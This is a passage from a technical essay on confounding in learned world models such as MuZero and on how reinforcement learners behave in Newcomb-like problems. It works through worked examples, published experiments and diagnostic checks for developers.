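Σ_z P(z | h) × Σₐ ψ(a | h, z) × E[r | h, z, a]

where h is the model's state. If ψ always hugs, the formula gives 0.25. If ψ follows the intention, it gives 0.5, which is the true value of a sensible trip to the forest, and the planner stays at home for 0.6.

The repair works because, among all the cases with the same intention, only exploration decides whether the agent hugs or runs. Exploration acts like the coin flip in the blood pressure trial, with a separate trial for each intention. The method therefore needs some exploration. Rezende and colleagues used a rate of 1% in their tree-search experiments. With two actions to choose from, an agent at that rate would hug about 5 of every 1,000 grizzlies against its intention. Without those hugs, there would be no data for estimating the −0.5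 in the table.

Other choices of z carry more information. The agent's whole internal state would work, but the model would then have to predict many numbers, most of them irrelevant. The policy's probabilities for the possible actions are a compromise. The intended action is especially convenient for MuZero, because its policy network already learns to predict it and can supply P(z | h). The search then needs extra nodes where it samples an intention before choosing an action.

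Another remedy is to keep the partial model and weight each recorded example by ψ(a | z)/π(a | z), so that the data resemble what the new rule would have produced. This is mathematically sound, but developers would have to refit the model for every rule they wanted to evaluate, and the weights vary widely when the new rule differs much from the old one.

### What the experiments found

For the forest example, Rezende and colleagues calculated exactly what each kind of model would learn from 500 randomly generated behaviour policies. The better the behaviour policy, the more the unrepaired model overestimated what the agent could earn. The repaired model never overestimated it. When the behaviour policy was very bad, planning with the repaired model could even produce a good rule, which was to do the opposite of the policy's intended action.

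Exploration reduces the bias, but slowly. If a faultless policy acts at random a fraction ε of the time, the conditional value of hugging is 1 − 0.75ε. This falls to 0.6 when ε is about 0.53, so an agent using the unrepaired model would keep going into the forest unless it acted at random in more than half of its encounters. With the repaired model, the agent stays at home at any exploration rate above zero.

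They also trained policies entirely inside learned models. The training data came from an agent that visited the forest half the time and acted correctly there with probability 0.9. Over 50 runs, the policy trained in the unrepaired model earned less than 0.6 while its model predicted more than 0.6. The policy trained in the repaired model earned 0.6, as predicted.

MiniPacman is a small maze game in which ghosts move partly at random. All the models learned from the same pretrained policy, so differences in exploration couldn't affect the comparison. The agent started against two ghosts, and a ghost moved with probability 0.5. The tree search used 50 simulations, and every result came from at least eight runs. The unrepaired model earned visibly less with both expectimax and MuZero-style search. Adding chance nodes, which make the search shallower, recovered some of the loss even though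 the outcomes sampled at those nodes didn't affect the unrepaired model's predictions. The search therefore changes how much a confounded model hurts performance, but not what the model's predictions mean.

The 3D experiment shows the bias in the model's generated video. An agent starts in a walled corridor, and food appears at random on the left or right. The trained agent looks for the food and walks towards it. Rezende and colleagues gave each model three opening frames that didn't reveal the food, together with the actions the agent had taken, and counted how often food appeared in the next 25 frames. They did this five times for each of 30 episodes, in each of five training runs. The repaired model generated food about 50% of the time, as it should. The unrepaired model generated it too often, because in its data a turn to the left usually meant the agent had seen food on the left. When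 they also gave the repaired model the real agent's action probabilities, food appeared consistently, because those probabilities reveal where the agent had seen it.

Later in training, the repaired model became overoptimistic too. By then the agent's policy was nearly deterministic, so its action probabilities almost completely determined its actions. Rezende and colleagues say that continued exploration avoids this problem. Developers who apply the repair early in training should repeat the test later.

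### Modelled chance outcomes

Stochastic MuZero changes the model in a way that bears on this problem, although its designers had a broader purpose. Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, introduced it because earlier versions of MuZero could learn only deterministic models. It splits each imagined step in two:

- An afterstate function takes a state and an action and returns an afterstate, the situation after the agent has acted and before chance has. In backgammon, this is the board after a move and before the opponent's roll of the dice.
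- The dynamics function takes the afterstate and a chance outcome, and returns the next state.

During training, an encoder turns the next real observation into one of a fixed set of codes, and the network learns to predict that code from the afterstate. The *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) uses 32 codes in all the experiments. During play, the search draws a code according to its predicted probability before it moves on to the next action.

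In the forest, one code could stand for the teddy and another for the grizzly. The search would find that hugging is worth 1 after the teddy code and that running is best after the grizzly code. It would value the trip at 0.5, and the agent would stay at home. The code serves the same purpose as Rezende and colleagues' z, but it comes from what the agent observed, whereas z comes from what the agent was about to do.

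A learned code may still omit details that the policy used, because 32 codes can't distinguish every possible camera image. Any omitted detail that affected the agent's action remains a confounder. Rezende and colleagues similarly warn that, in a version of their method that groups observations into clusters, a cluster isn't guaranteed to block the confounding unless the observation can be perfectly reconstructed from it.

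The learned codes seem to have captured the main source of chance in the games tested. Schrittwieser (2022) reports in a blog post that the model learned 21 outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and a single outcome in Go. In the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed MuZero. We would expect this result if confounding had held MuZero back, but a deterministic model has other handicaps in a game of chance, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects from that of confounding.

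An opponent can play the same role as chance. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, 2021) tested a model with discrete codes on chess, treating the opponent as part of the environment. The model significantly outperformed a version of MuZero that learned from recorded data. Confounding would be a natural problem here. Suppose a player threatens the opponent's queen and captures it on the next move. In recorded games, that pair of moves appears mainly when the opponent overlooked the threat. A model that receives only the player's own moves will therefore overrate the plan, because the recorded player saw the opponent's mistake before making the capture.

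### Taking one's own action as evidence

In the forest example, the agent gets the missing information after it has started planning. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, study cases where the source of the data had information that the agent never gets. Their agents imitate an expert and don't search, but the calculation also applies to planners.

One of two boxes contains a prize, worth 1, and the other a frog, worth −1. Each arrangement has probability 0.5. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's choices and their results, and never sees the arrangement, finds that every opened box contained the prize:

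P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1

where θ is the arrangement. As a forecast about the expert, this is correct. Now an agent uses the model to act for itself. It has no idea which box to open, so it picks one at random, and conditioning on that choice makes it certain that it picked the right one. If it treats the choice as an intervention, its belief about the arrangement stays at 0.5:

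P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 0.5

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. A planner that maximised the conditional prediction would value either box at 1, so it would open a box whose true average value is 0 rather than take a guaranteed payment of 0.9.

The correct answer also depends on the causal order, which the records don't contain. Ortega and colleagues consider a variant in which the arrangement depends on the action, as it would if someone put the prize in whichever box the agent chose. The recorded actions and results could be the same, but P(prize | do(a)) would be 1.

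Self-delusion can build up over time. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. A noisy expert chooses the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. An imitator that doesn't know which arm is best has to infer it from its pulls and their results. If it treats its own pulls as the expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is best, relative to any other single arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A pull that pays nothing should cut those odds to a third, but the two effects together double them, so even a failure makes the imitator more confident in the arm.

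Each method was run three times for 20 rounds. The imitator settled on the best arm once and on a wrong arm twice when it treated its past actions as evidence. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of all three runs. Three runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but the arithmetic explains the difference.

Ortega and colleagues point out that control theory and reinforcement learning normally avoid self-delusion through a convention that places the agent outside the probability model, so that an action only selects which distribution applies. This notation doesn't change what a network learns from confounded records, so inferring from it that MuZero's predictions are interventional is no safer than Kokotajlo's opposite conclusion.

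### Whether the error is evidential decision theory

An evidentialist would not use the estimate of 1 to value the trip, even though it is a conditional expectation. The agent in the forest is therefore not following EDT, and its mistake does not show that EDT has failed.

At the start, the agent can visit the forest or stay at home. Its expected utility given that it visits the forest is an average over what it will do there. If it will hug teddies and run from grizzlies, it hugs half the time for a utility of 1 and runs half the time for a utility of 0, so E[U | forest] = 0.5. This is less than the 0.6 from staying at home, so the evidentialist stays at home. Suppose instead that the agent could commit in advance to hugging whatever appears. The commitment is no evidence about the bear, because the agent makes it before seeing one. The expected utility of this plan is 0.25, so the evidentialist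 again stays at home.

The figure of 1 appears only when the search takes a maximum over the second action. In the data, an agent that chose "hug" had already seen the bear, but the planner treats "hug" as an action it can choose before leaving home. Its plan is to hug whatever appears, and the data contain almost no examples of that.

The boxes work the same way. An evidentialist who knows that it chose at random, without the expert's information, has no reason to treat its choice as a clue. It expects a 0.5 chance of a prize, as a causal decision theorist would. This resembles the tickle defence, in which an agent that already knows what moved it to act learns nothing more from the act.

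An agent's being misled by a confounder is not evidence that it follows EDT rather than CDT. EDT only tells an agent to maximise expected utility under its own conditional probabilities, so if the model's figure is 1, an agent that goes to the forest can consistently be described as following EDT with a bad model. But a causal decision theorist who mistook the model's table for a table of causal effects would also go there.

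Kokotajlo's argument fails at its last step. A partial model trained on recorded actions can approximate conditional probabilities, as he supposed, but those probabilities describe what happened when the behaviour policy acted on its own information. EDT requires probabilities conditional on the planner's action, given everything the planner knows. The two coincide when the data come from agents in the same position as the planner, with the same information and the same way of choosing. The real disagreement between EDT and CDT is about correlations that persist under those conditions, such as one created by a predictor.

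Comparing forecasts with results can help distinguish these cases. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, an EDT agent forecasts $900,000 for taking one box and receives $900,000 on average. The misled agent in the forest forecasts 1 but receives at most 0.5, and the agent with the boxes forecasts that it will certainly get a prize but gets one only half the time. A large gap between forecast and result for the actions an agent takes suggests that its model describes someone else's choices.

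### Data recorded from people and other policies

An agent that learns from its own games can in principle log whatever influenced its actions. Recent robot models such as V-JEPA 2-AC depend on recordings of people, and developers who train on such recordings can't log whatever influenced those people's actions.

Suppose human operators lift full cups slowly and empty cups quickly, and the camera images don't show what is inside the cups. Only full cups can spill, so the recordings contain more spills after slow lifts. A model trained on these recordings would predict that a fast lift is safer, and a planner set up to avoid spills would lift every cup quickly. Planning only one step ahead, as V-JEPA 2-AC did in its main comparison, wouldn't prevent this, because the operator already knew whether the cup was full when the step began.

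An operator's intentions are less of a problem than the operator's knowledge. If an intention affected the result only through the recorded movements, giving the model those movements is enough. The contents of the cup, which the operator knew, affect the result directly, so they are a confounder.

Ortega and colleagues describe a way to train an imitator without self-delusion while the expert is available. The agent's own action takes effect, and the expert then reveals what it would have done, which becomes the training target. This is impossible with fixed recordings, because once the agent departs from the recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Another recording that begins with the agent's action might come from a task with a different hidden setting. In 2021 they called the problem open and stressed that even a dataset containing every possible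 sequence wouldn't solve it. Developers have to add assumptions about what the hidden setting could be.

*Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics* (2020) argues that existing world models ignore confounders and so can't answer questions about what would have happened under a different policy. Its models estimate these hidden factors from the data, and it reports that they make better counterfactual predictions and reduce the number of samples needed in reinforcement learning. The tests involved simple physical reasoning, where a hidden factor such as an object's mass affects how things move. In other settings, hidden factors may not leave such evidence. For example, if a full cup and an empty one look the same on video until the full one spills, there is little in the earlier footage from which to infer the contents.

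The problem is smaller when observations are rich. Ortega and colleagues note that in many domains the observations implicitly reveal the task, so conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. In the cups example, a second camera above the table might be enough.

### Listing what the behaviour policy saw

One can check an existing agent for confounders by listing everything that could have influenced the recorded actions, then removing whatever the model also receives. Anything left that can affect the outcome other than through those actions is a possible confounder.

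| Model | What could influence the recorded actions | What the model receives | What may be left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | each new observation during the game | observations up to the present, then actions only | anything that chance or an opponent reveals later |
| Stochastic MuZero | the same | the same, plus one code for each imagined step | details that the code omits |
| Rezende and colleagues' repaired model | the same | observations up to the present, then actions and z | nothing the policy observed, if there is enough exploration |
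| V-JEPA 2-AC | whatever the operator saw or knew | camera features, arm positions and movements | things outside the picture, and properties such as weight |

The list should include who was acting. If recordings come from several operators, a skilled one may favour a particular grip and also do better afterwards for other reasons, so the grip will look better than it is. The same problem can arise when the training data mix games from older and newer versions of the same agent.

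If developers can run the agent, they can test each item left on the list. The most direct test is to fix a later action in advance, carry it out whatever the agent observes, and compare the average result with the model's prediction. In the forest, an unrepaired model would predict 1 for hugging, but the average result would be 0.25. A less disruptive test is to retrain the model on data with more random exploration. The true effect of an action doesn't depend on how often the agent explores, so a predicted value that moves steadily towards the result for random actions suggests confounding. If the prediction also depends on the agent's later behaviour, developers should keep that behaviour the same in both datasets.

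A developer may also be able to see the error inside the model. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero with a decoder to reconstruct observations, and studied its hidden states in two board games and three Atari games. A developer could use such a decoder to view the imagined scene after "visit the forest" and again after adding "hug". Hugging can't change which bear was already there, so if a blurred bear became a teddy when the planner added the hug, that would reveal the confounding directly.

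## What such an agent learns when something predicts it

In the forest example and the example of the boxes with the frog, the misleading correlations disappear when the training data come from an agent in the planner's position. A predictor can create a correlation that remains even in such data. Whether a trained model learns that correlation depends on exactly what the predictor forecasts and how many different policies generated the data.

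Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give an example from traffic. Suppose a developer tests a self-driving car by having it choose at random each day between careful and more aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. Careful driving presumably wins, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But once many careful cars are on the road, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut them off. Journeys become longer than in the test, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The test couldn't reveal this because the other drivers are responding to the car's policy, and throughout the test that policy was to choose at random.

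Their version of Newcomb's problem has small payoffs:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 10 | 0 |
| Two boxes | 15 | 5 |

A model that learns average payoffs from records of this game will value one box at 10 × P(full | one box) and two boxes at 5 + 10 × P(full | two boxes), where both probabilities are frequencies in the records. A planner that maximises these values takes one box if

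P(full | one box) − P(full | two boxes) > 0.5

So the choice depends on how much more often the box was full in the one-box records than in the two-box records. With Newcomb's original sums, this gap only has to exceed 0.001 for the agent to take one box, because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000.

### A predictor that foresees the action itself

Suppose the predictor forecasts the action the agent actually takes, and is right 90% of the time whether the agent chose deliberately or was exploring at random. The box is then full in 90% of the one-box records and 10% of the two-box records, a gap of 0.8. The model therefore predicts a payoff of 9 for one box and 6 for two, and the planner takes one box.

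Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical foundations for AI alignment, argues that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to taking one box in repeated Newcomb problems, because that choice earns the money. This happens even though reinforcement learning looks like CDT, in that the agent's model contains no causes of its own actions, which it just sets. According to Kosoy, the agent comes to believe that taking one box makes the money appear in it, so the "causal" relations in its learned model are not physical ones.

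More exploration wouldn't correct this belief. Random exploration normally works like the coin flip in the blood pressure trial, but here the predictor foresees the coin flip, so the results still support the belief. MacDermott and colleagues' account of CDT implies that estimating the physical effect of the action would require random choices that no predictor could have foreseen. A developer who set the planner to maximise E[U | do(a)], and estimated those values from the agent's own exploration, would therefore also get an agent that takes one box, so taking one box wouldn't show that the agent follows EDT.

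Oesterheld (2018) reaches a related conclusion in a short note, *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*. The note considers an agent that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and does whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems before. This procedure results in EDT. Oesterheld calls the proof trivial but thinks the result helps explain how simple AI methods behave in such problems.

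Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a case of this kind. An underwater robot and a human in a small submarine each decide whether to repair a leak, and they can't communicate. The robot's costs are:

| | Human repairs | Human doesn't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Robot repairs | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Robot doesn't repair | 1,000 | 3,000 |

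Whatever the human does, the robot saves 1,000 by not repairing, just as taking the second box always adds money in Newcomb's problem. But in their expected-utility calculation, the robot's and the human's choices match with a fixed probability, and repairing is better once that probability exceeds 0.75. Bell and colleagues' payoffs give the same threshold, because there too the tempting action adds half as much as a favorable response from the other side.

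Meyer and colleagues tested two simple learners that had no world model and no programmed decision theory. One used SARSA, a standard method that adjusts its value estimates after each action, and the other averaged past payouts. Each played 10,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 50 runs. Both learned to repair when the probability was high and not to repair when it was low. Near the threshold of 0.75, the SARSA agent chose at random because its values for the two actions were almost equal.

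Kosoy points out that a perfect predictor needs either an agent that never randomises or access to the agent's random numbers. Such access is plausible for software, because programs usually compute their random numbers from a starting value, called a seed. A predictor with the agent's code and seed could work out every exploratory move, and a copy of the agent with the same seed would make the same moves.

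A predictor that learns from the agent's record needs less access to the agent, but it poses a different problem. If it predicts that the agent will repeat its last choice, taking two boxes gains 5 now and loses 10 in the next round. An agent that discounts the next round by a factor γ does better with one box if γ is above 0.5. EDT and CDT agree on this, because the choice in one round causes the forecast in the next. What the agent learns may depend on how the developers divide up training. If they treat each round as a separate game, the returns that MuZero learns from stop at the end of the round and leave out the loss of 10.

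### A predictor that knows only the policy

Bell and colleagues study a predictor that knows the agent's policy but not its random draws. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the box is full with probability p, whichever action the agent then happens to take. For a fixed policy, the gap in the records is therefore zero:

| Chance of taking one box, p | Average for one box, 10p | Average for two boxes, 5 + 10p | What the policy earns, 5 + 5p |
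|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The last column weights the two averages by how often the agent takes each action: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p. This is highest when p = 1, so the best policy is to take one box every time. Yet under every policy, including that one, taking two boxes yields 5 more on average than taking one.

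Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), in which rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, in which they can also depend directly on the agent's policy π. They write q_π(a | s) for the true expected return of taking action a in state s when the agent follows π. Their value-based, model-free learners keep an estimate Q of this return for each action and choose mainly by comparing the estimates. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it occasionally explores at random. A softmax learner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where the temperature β falls over time, making its choices less random.

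Their main theorem says that if such a learner's policy settles down, it must settle on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if its chosen actions are still the best ones given that the agent follows that policy:

π(a | s) > 0 only if q_π(a | s) = max_b q_π(b | s)

The theorem requires that the agent eventually pick, almost every time, an action whose estimate is the highest or very close to it. It also requires that, if the agent's policy settles, its estimates approach the true values under that policy. The idea of the proof is that if the agent kept taking an action that was worse than another under its own policy, accurate estimates would eventually show this and the agent would drop it. If it was neglecting a better action, it would discover that action through continued exploration.

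In Newcomb's problem, always taking two boxes is the only ratifiable policy, because two boxes pay 5 more than one under every policy. A learner that settles on a policy must therefore settle on this one, and earn 5 when it could have earned 10. This can happen even if its estimates are correct throughout. At p = 0.9 it learns that one box pays 9 and two pay 14, so it takes two boxes more often. The predictor adjusts and both averages fall, eventually to 0 and 5, but two boxes always pay more. In a training run, reward would fall while the model's predictions stayed accurate. The confounded agent in the forest, by contrast, made forecasts that were too high.

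The idea of ratifiability comes from philosophy, where ratificationism holds, very roughly, that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects are the best given that decision. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act. They take no side on whether rationality requires ratifiability, which philosophers still dispute.

A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose the agent and an opponent with the same policy each choose a or b. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable, because switching alone earns nothing. Choosing a one third of the time is also ratifiable. Ratifiability doesn't determine which of these policies a learner reaches, so two agents with the same code could end up with different policies because of different early experience.

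### Why the two results are compatible

Kosoy's claim and the theorem concern different predictors, so they don't conflict. In a footnote, Bell and colleagues say that the predictor in most versions of Newcomb's problem forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. This version is an ordinary MDP, because the expected reward depends only on the action. Standard learners then converge to the best action, which is to take one box if the predictor is accurate enough. Kosoy has said that a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities is a harder case, because the agent can hardly discover from experience that the predictor does this.

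Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI. An AI can at least act pseudo-randomly, they argue, while anyone with its source code may know the probabilities. That seems right for a predictor that has the code but not the seed. Real predictors could also fall in between. Suppose one foresees the actual action in a fraction λ of rounds and otherwise goes by the policy. Then

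P(full | one box) = λ + (1 − λ)p

P(full | two boxes) = (1 − λ)p

and the gap is λ, whatever the policy. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, a well-trained model favours one box if λ is above 0.5. With Newcomb's original sums, it does so if λ is above 0.001, although it would take a great many rounds to learn such a small difference.

The theorem also depends on the agent comparing actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner that compares whole policies on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. A predictor of accuracy α reads the policy, which takes one box with probability p, and predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The planner took one box whenever α was above 0.55, which was the best policy. If it had compared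 single actions instead, with the same predictor and payoffs, taking two boxes would have come out ahead by 1 at every accuracy. The developers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn them from experience.

### Agents that stop exploring

If an agent stops trying some actions, its estimates of their values can stay wrong forever. For this case, Bell and colleagues prove the weaker result that all the actions the agent still takes must have the same true value under its policy. Any policy that always takes the same action satisfies this, including always taking one box. An agent that stopped exploring early could therefore keep taking one box because its estimate for taking two was out of date.

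A planner with a world model differs slightly, because its search evaluates taking two boxes even if the agent never does so. If the training data contain few or no rounds of two-boxing, the model's prediction is an extrapolation from other situations. The model might predict a payoff of 15, 5 or something else, and a small change in training could alter the agent's choice. Counting the records for each action would reveal the problem, and forcing the agent to try the neglected action a few times would show its current payoff.

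### Agents that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that every Newcomblike decision process has a ratifiable policy if its rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. But a learner may be unable to reach it. Their first example is an old problem called Death in Damascus. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he expects to find the traveller. The reward is 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. If Death knows the policy but not the result of the random draw, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time, for an average reward of 5.

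An ε-greedy learner never mixes evenly, because it always favours the action it currently values most. It goes to Aleppo until it learns that Death is usually there, then returns to Damascus, and keeps switching in this way. A softmax learner can do better. In a variant where dying in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Bell and colleagues simulated 5,000 rounds per run, with at least 20,000 runs for each cooling rate, and found that softmax learners reliably reached this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

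Lowering a softmax learner's temperature slowly doesn't always make its policy settle. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mix, but a learner close to that mix tends to move away from it. They prove that a softmax learner with falling temperature almost surely never settles there. In another example, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses its moves with the same probabilities as the agent, and the reward is 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. In five runs each, the softmax and ε-greedy learners kept shifting between actions, and the ε-greedy learner's swings became longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that neither kind of learner ever settles in this game, but they haven't proved it.

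Even if the policy never settles, the shares of rounds in which the agent takes each action may settle. If they do, and the learner is almost deterministic at any given moment, then all the actions whose share stays above zero must give the same reward when the agent takes them every time. Death in Damascus meets this condition because a traveller who always goes to the same city gets 0, whichever city it is.

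Swings like these are easy to mistake for training instability. If a predictor is causing them, the reward for each newly favoured action should start high and fall as the predictor's forecasts adjust. Developers who control the predictor can also test for this by temporarily freezing its forecast. The swings should then stop, because one action will stay better than the others.

### From value learners to planners

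Bell and colleagues leave model-based agents, such as MuZero, for future work. Their theorem doesn't depend much on how the agent arrives at its estimates, so under several assumptions their argument should also hold for these agents if we read Q as the value that the planner computes for an action from the model's predictions.

The planner must end up choosing the action with the highest computed value. MuZero does this only approximately, because its search is limited and it chooses actions partly at random during training.

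The model must become accurate about what each action leads to under the agent's current policy. This requires continued exploration, a large enough network and training data in which old policies gradually lose their influence. The model must also avoid the kind of confounding that Rezende and colleagues found in partial models. Such confounding isn't an issue in Newcomb's problem with one action per round, but it could be in a longer game.

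Finally, the planner must compare actions while the model takes the policy as given, as in MuZero. If the planner instead gave the model each policy it was considering as input and compared policies by their results, the argument would no longer apply.

Under these assumptions, MuZero's search with a well-trained model would take two boxes against a predictor that knows only the policy. The search code would not need any explicit reference to causation. The model would have learned from exploration that the box is equally likely to be full whichever action the agent takes, which a CDT agent also believes.

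### Data from several policies

MuZero trains on stored games, and its policy changes as it learns, so the store can contain games from several policies. The following example uses Bell and colleagues' payoffs but is not one of their results. Suppose the predictor knows only the policy, and half the records come from a policy that takes one box 90% of the time and half from one that does so 10% of the time.

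Under the first policy, one box pays 9 on average and two pay 14. Under the second, they pay 1 and 6. But the first policy supplied 90% of all the one-box records, and the second supplied 90% of all the two-box records. A model that doesn't know which policy a record came from therefore learns

- one box: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2
- two boxes: 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.8

The planner takes one box, although two boxes pay 5 more under either policy. In general, if a share wᵢ of the records comes from policy πᵢ, the model learns

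E[r | a] = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(a) qᵢ(a) / Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(a)

where qᵢ(a) is the average reward for action a under that policy. The policy is a confounder here, because it influences both the action and the contents of the box.

The result depends on the mixture, and the mixture changes as new games replace old ones. If the agent now follows the 90% policy, with 10% exploration, its records become a growing share of the data:

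| Share of records from the 90% policy | One box | Two boxes | The planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.2 | 6.8 | one box |
| 75% | 8.7 | 8.0 | one box |
| 85% | 8.8 | 9.1 | two boxes |
| 100% | 9.0 | 14.0 | two boxes |

The choice reverses at about 83% because the records in the store have changed. Many of the old two-box records, most of which paid only 5, have left the store, and about a third of the two-box records now come from exploration under the 90% policy, where two boxes usually pay 15. The code, the network's architecture and the predictor are the same as before.

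The agent then starts to take two boxes, and its new records eventually reduce the share of records from the 90% policy again. The model may then favour one box again, so the agent can alternate for as long as training continues. If that share falls below about 17%, the model favours two boxes and the agent keeps taking both.

Keeping every record can make the effect last much longer. Suppose a log starts with 1,000 rounds from a policy that takes one box 1% of the time, and the developers then switch to a policy that takes one box 99% of the time. A model that averages over the whole log starts to favour one box after about a dozen new rounds and continues to favour it for about 95,000, because only one new round in a hundred adds data on taking both boxes. Bell and colleagues' theorem still holds, since it describes where a learner can settle in the long run, but developers may stop training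 long before then.

The fix that Rezende and colleagues propose for the forest example would remove this confounding too. If the model also received the policy's action probabilities as input, it would learn that taking two boxes pays 5 more under each policy. A planner that held this input fixed at the current policy's probabilities would then take two boxes, and the agent would earn less even though its model made better predictions.

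Pooled data can contain information that a randomised test misses. In the traffic example, records from several software versions, each on the road long enough for other drivers to learn how it behaves, could show that cars with a reputation for caution have longer journey times. A developer needs to know this when choosing which version to release. But a single decision about whether to brake at a junction can't change the car's reputation, so a planner that bases that decision on the pooled records may be too aggressive.

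### Training signals and decision theories

Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that even a very capable system could have lasting flaws in its decision-making that appear only in unusual situations. As part of this argument, Casper describes which training methods would push an agent towards each decision theory.

Casper expects the agent to learn a form of EDT if the learning signal contains only what the agent did and what followed. In Newcomb's problem, it would find that taking one box regularly earns more. Adding what the other action would have earned to the signal pushes the agent towards CDT, because taking both boxes always earns more in that comparison. Casper adds that imagined experience of this kind would be enough to have this effect.

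The first half is right for a predictor that foresees the action, but not in general. Bell and colleagues' learners receive only facts about their own actions and rewards, and if the predictor knows only their policy, they can settle only on taking both boxes. Casper cites their work to support a different point, about agents that see what is in the boxes before choosing. The same problem applies to Casper's other example, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and an agent that learns only from facts learns not to smoke. A single agent either has the lesion or doesn't, so the correlation between smoking and the lesion appears only in data pooled from many agents, not in the agent's own history.

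The second half is more robust, but it needs a source for the counterfactual signal. If the experimenter opens both boxes after each round and reports what the other choice would have paid, the report holds the contents fixed. That decision determines what the counterfactual means, and a model trained on these reports will learn that two boxes always pay more. If the agent's own model generates the imagined experience, that experience will repeat whatever the model has already learned. For example, a model that predicts 9 for one box and 6 for two would generate imagined rounds that favour one box.

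Casper also separates training methods by whether they produce agents that reconsider their plans after an observation. An agent that learns the value of each state from present and future rewards will choose what is best from that state onwards, so it takes both boxes when they are transparent. MuZero learns this way, since its value targets contain only rewards from the current step onwards.

Casper suggests that an agent could learn policy-level choice through a policy gradient method, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions according to the rewards that accompanied them. Casper expects this method to optimise the policy as a whole if it credits each action with the rewards of the whole episode, including earlier ones. This seems too optimistic, because with transparent boxes all the money arrives after the choice, so including earlier rewards changes nothing.

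Earlier rewards could matter if a predictor paid the agent in advance for a choice it expected the agent to make later. But if the predictor knows only the policy, the payment is the same whichever action the agent samples. Crediting the payment to the action then adds noise to the updates without changing the average update. The method would work as Casper describes only if the payment varied with the sampled action, so the outcome again depends on what the predictor foresees.

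### Checking the predictor and the data

Developers who suspect that something predicts their agent should first find out whether the predictor can foresee exploratory actions. They can ask who has the agent's code, who has its random seed, and whether the agent draws its random numbers before or after the predictor acts. They can also test this directly by comparing how often the box was full for each action, using only exploratory rounds from a single version of the agent. If nobody can see inside the box, they have to compare payoffs instead. Repeating the test with random numbers drawn from a physical source after the prediction would show how much the result depended on the seed.

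The next step is to find out how far back the training data go. If each record is labeled with the version of the agent that produced it, developers can compute the same gap both within one version and across all the data.

| Gap in one version's exploratory rounds | Gap across all the training data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| large | large | the predictor foresees the actions, and a choice of one box should last |
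| near zero | large | the data mix several policies, and the choice may reverse as old records leave |
| near zero | near zero | the predictor responds to the policy at most, and the planner should take two boxes |

The test needs enough exploratory rounds to estimate the gap accurately. At an exploration rate of 1%, 10,000 rounds include about 100 exploratory ones, or about 50 for each action, so the estimated gap could easily be off by 0.2. An error of that size is acceptable if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.001. Retraining the model on only the newest version's records is a useful second test, because if the agent's choice then changes, the original choice must have depended on the older data.

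Developers should repeat these checks if what the predictor can access changes after training. A model that learned from exploration nobody could foresee will still assign a higher value to taking two boxes, even if a later predictor has the seed and forecasts every action correctly. Until the model trains on new records, the planner will take two boxes, and the opaque one will usually be empty.

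## How much the learned policy and value networks decide

MuZero's search uses two learned components besides the world model. The policy network steers the search towards some actions, and the value network estimates the total reward expected after the last imagined step. Both come from earlier training, and they can influence the search so strongly that the agent keeps making the choices that training favoured, even when the search code and the world model alone would lead to different ones.

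### An action the search never tries

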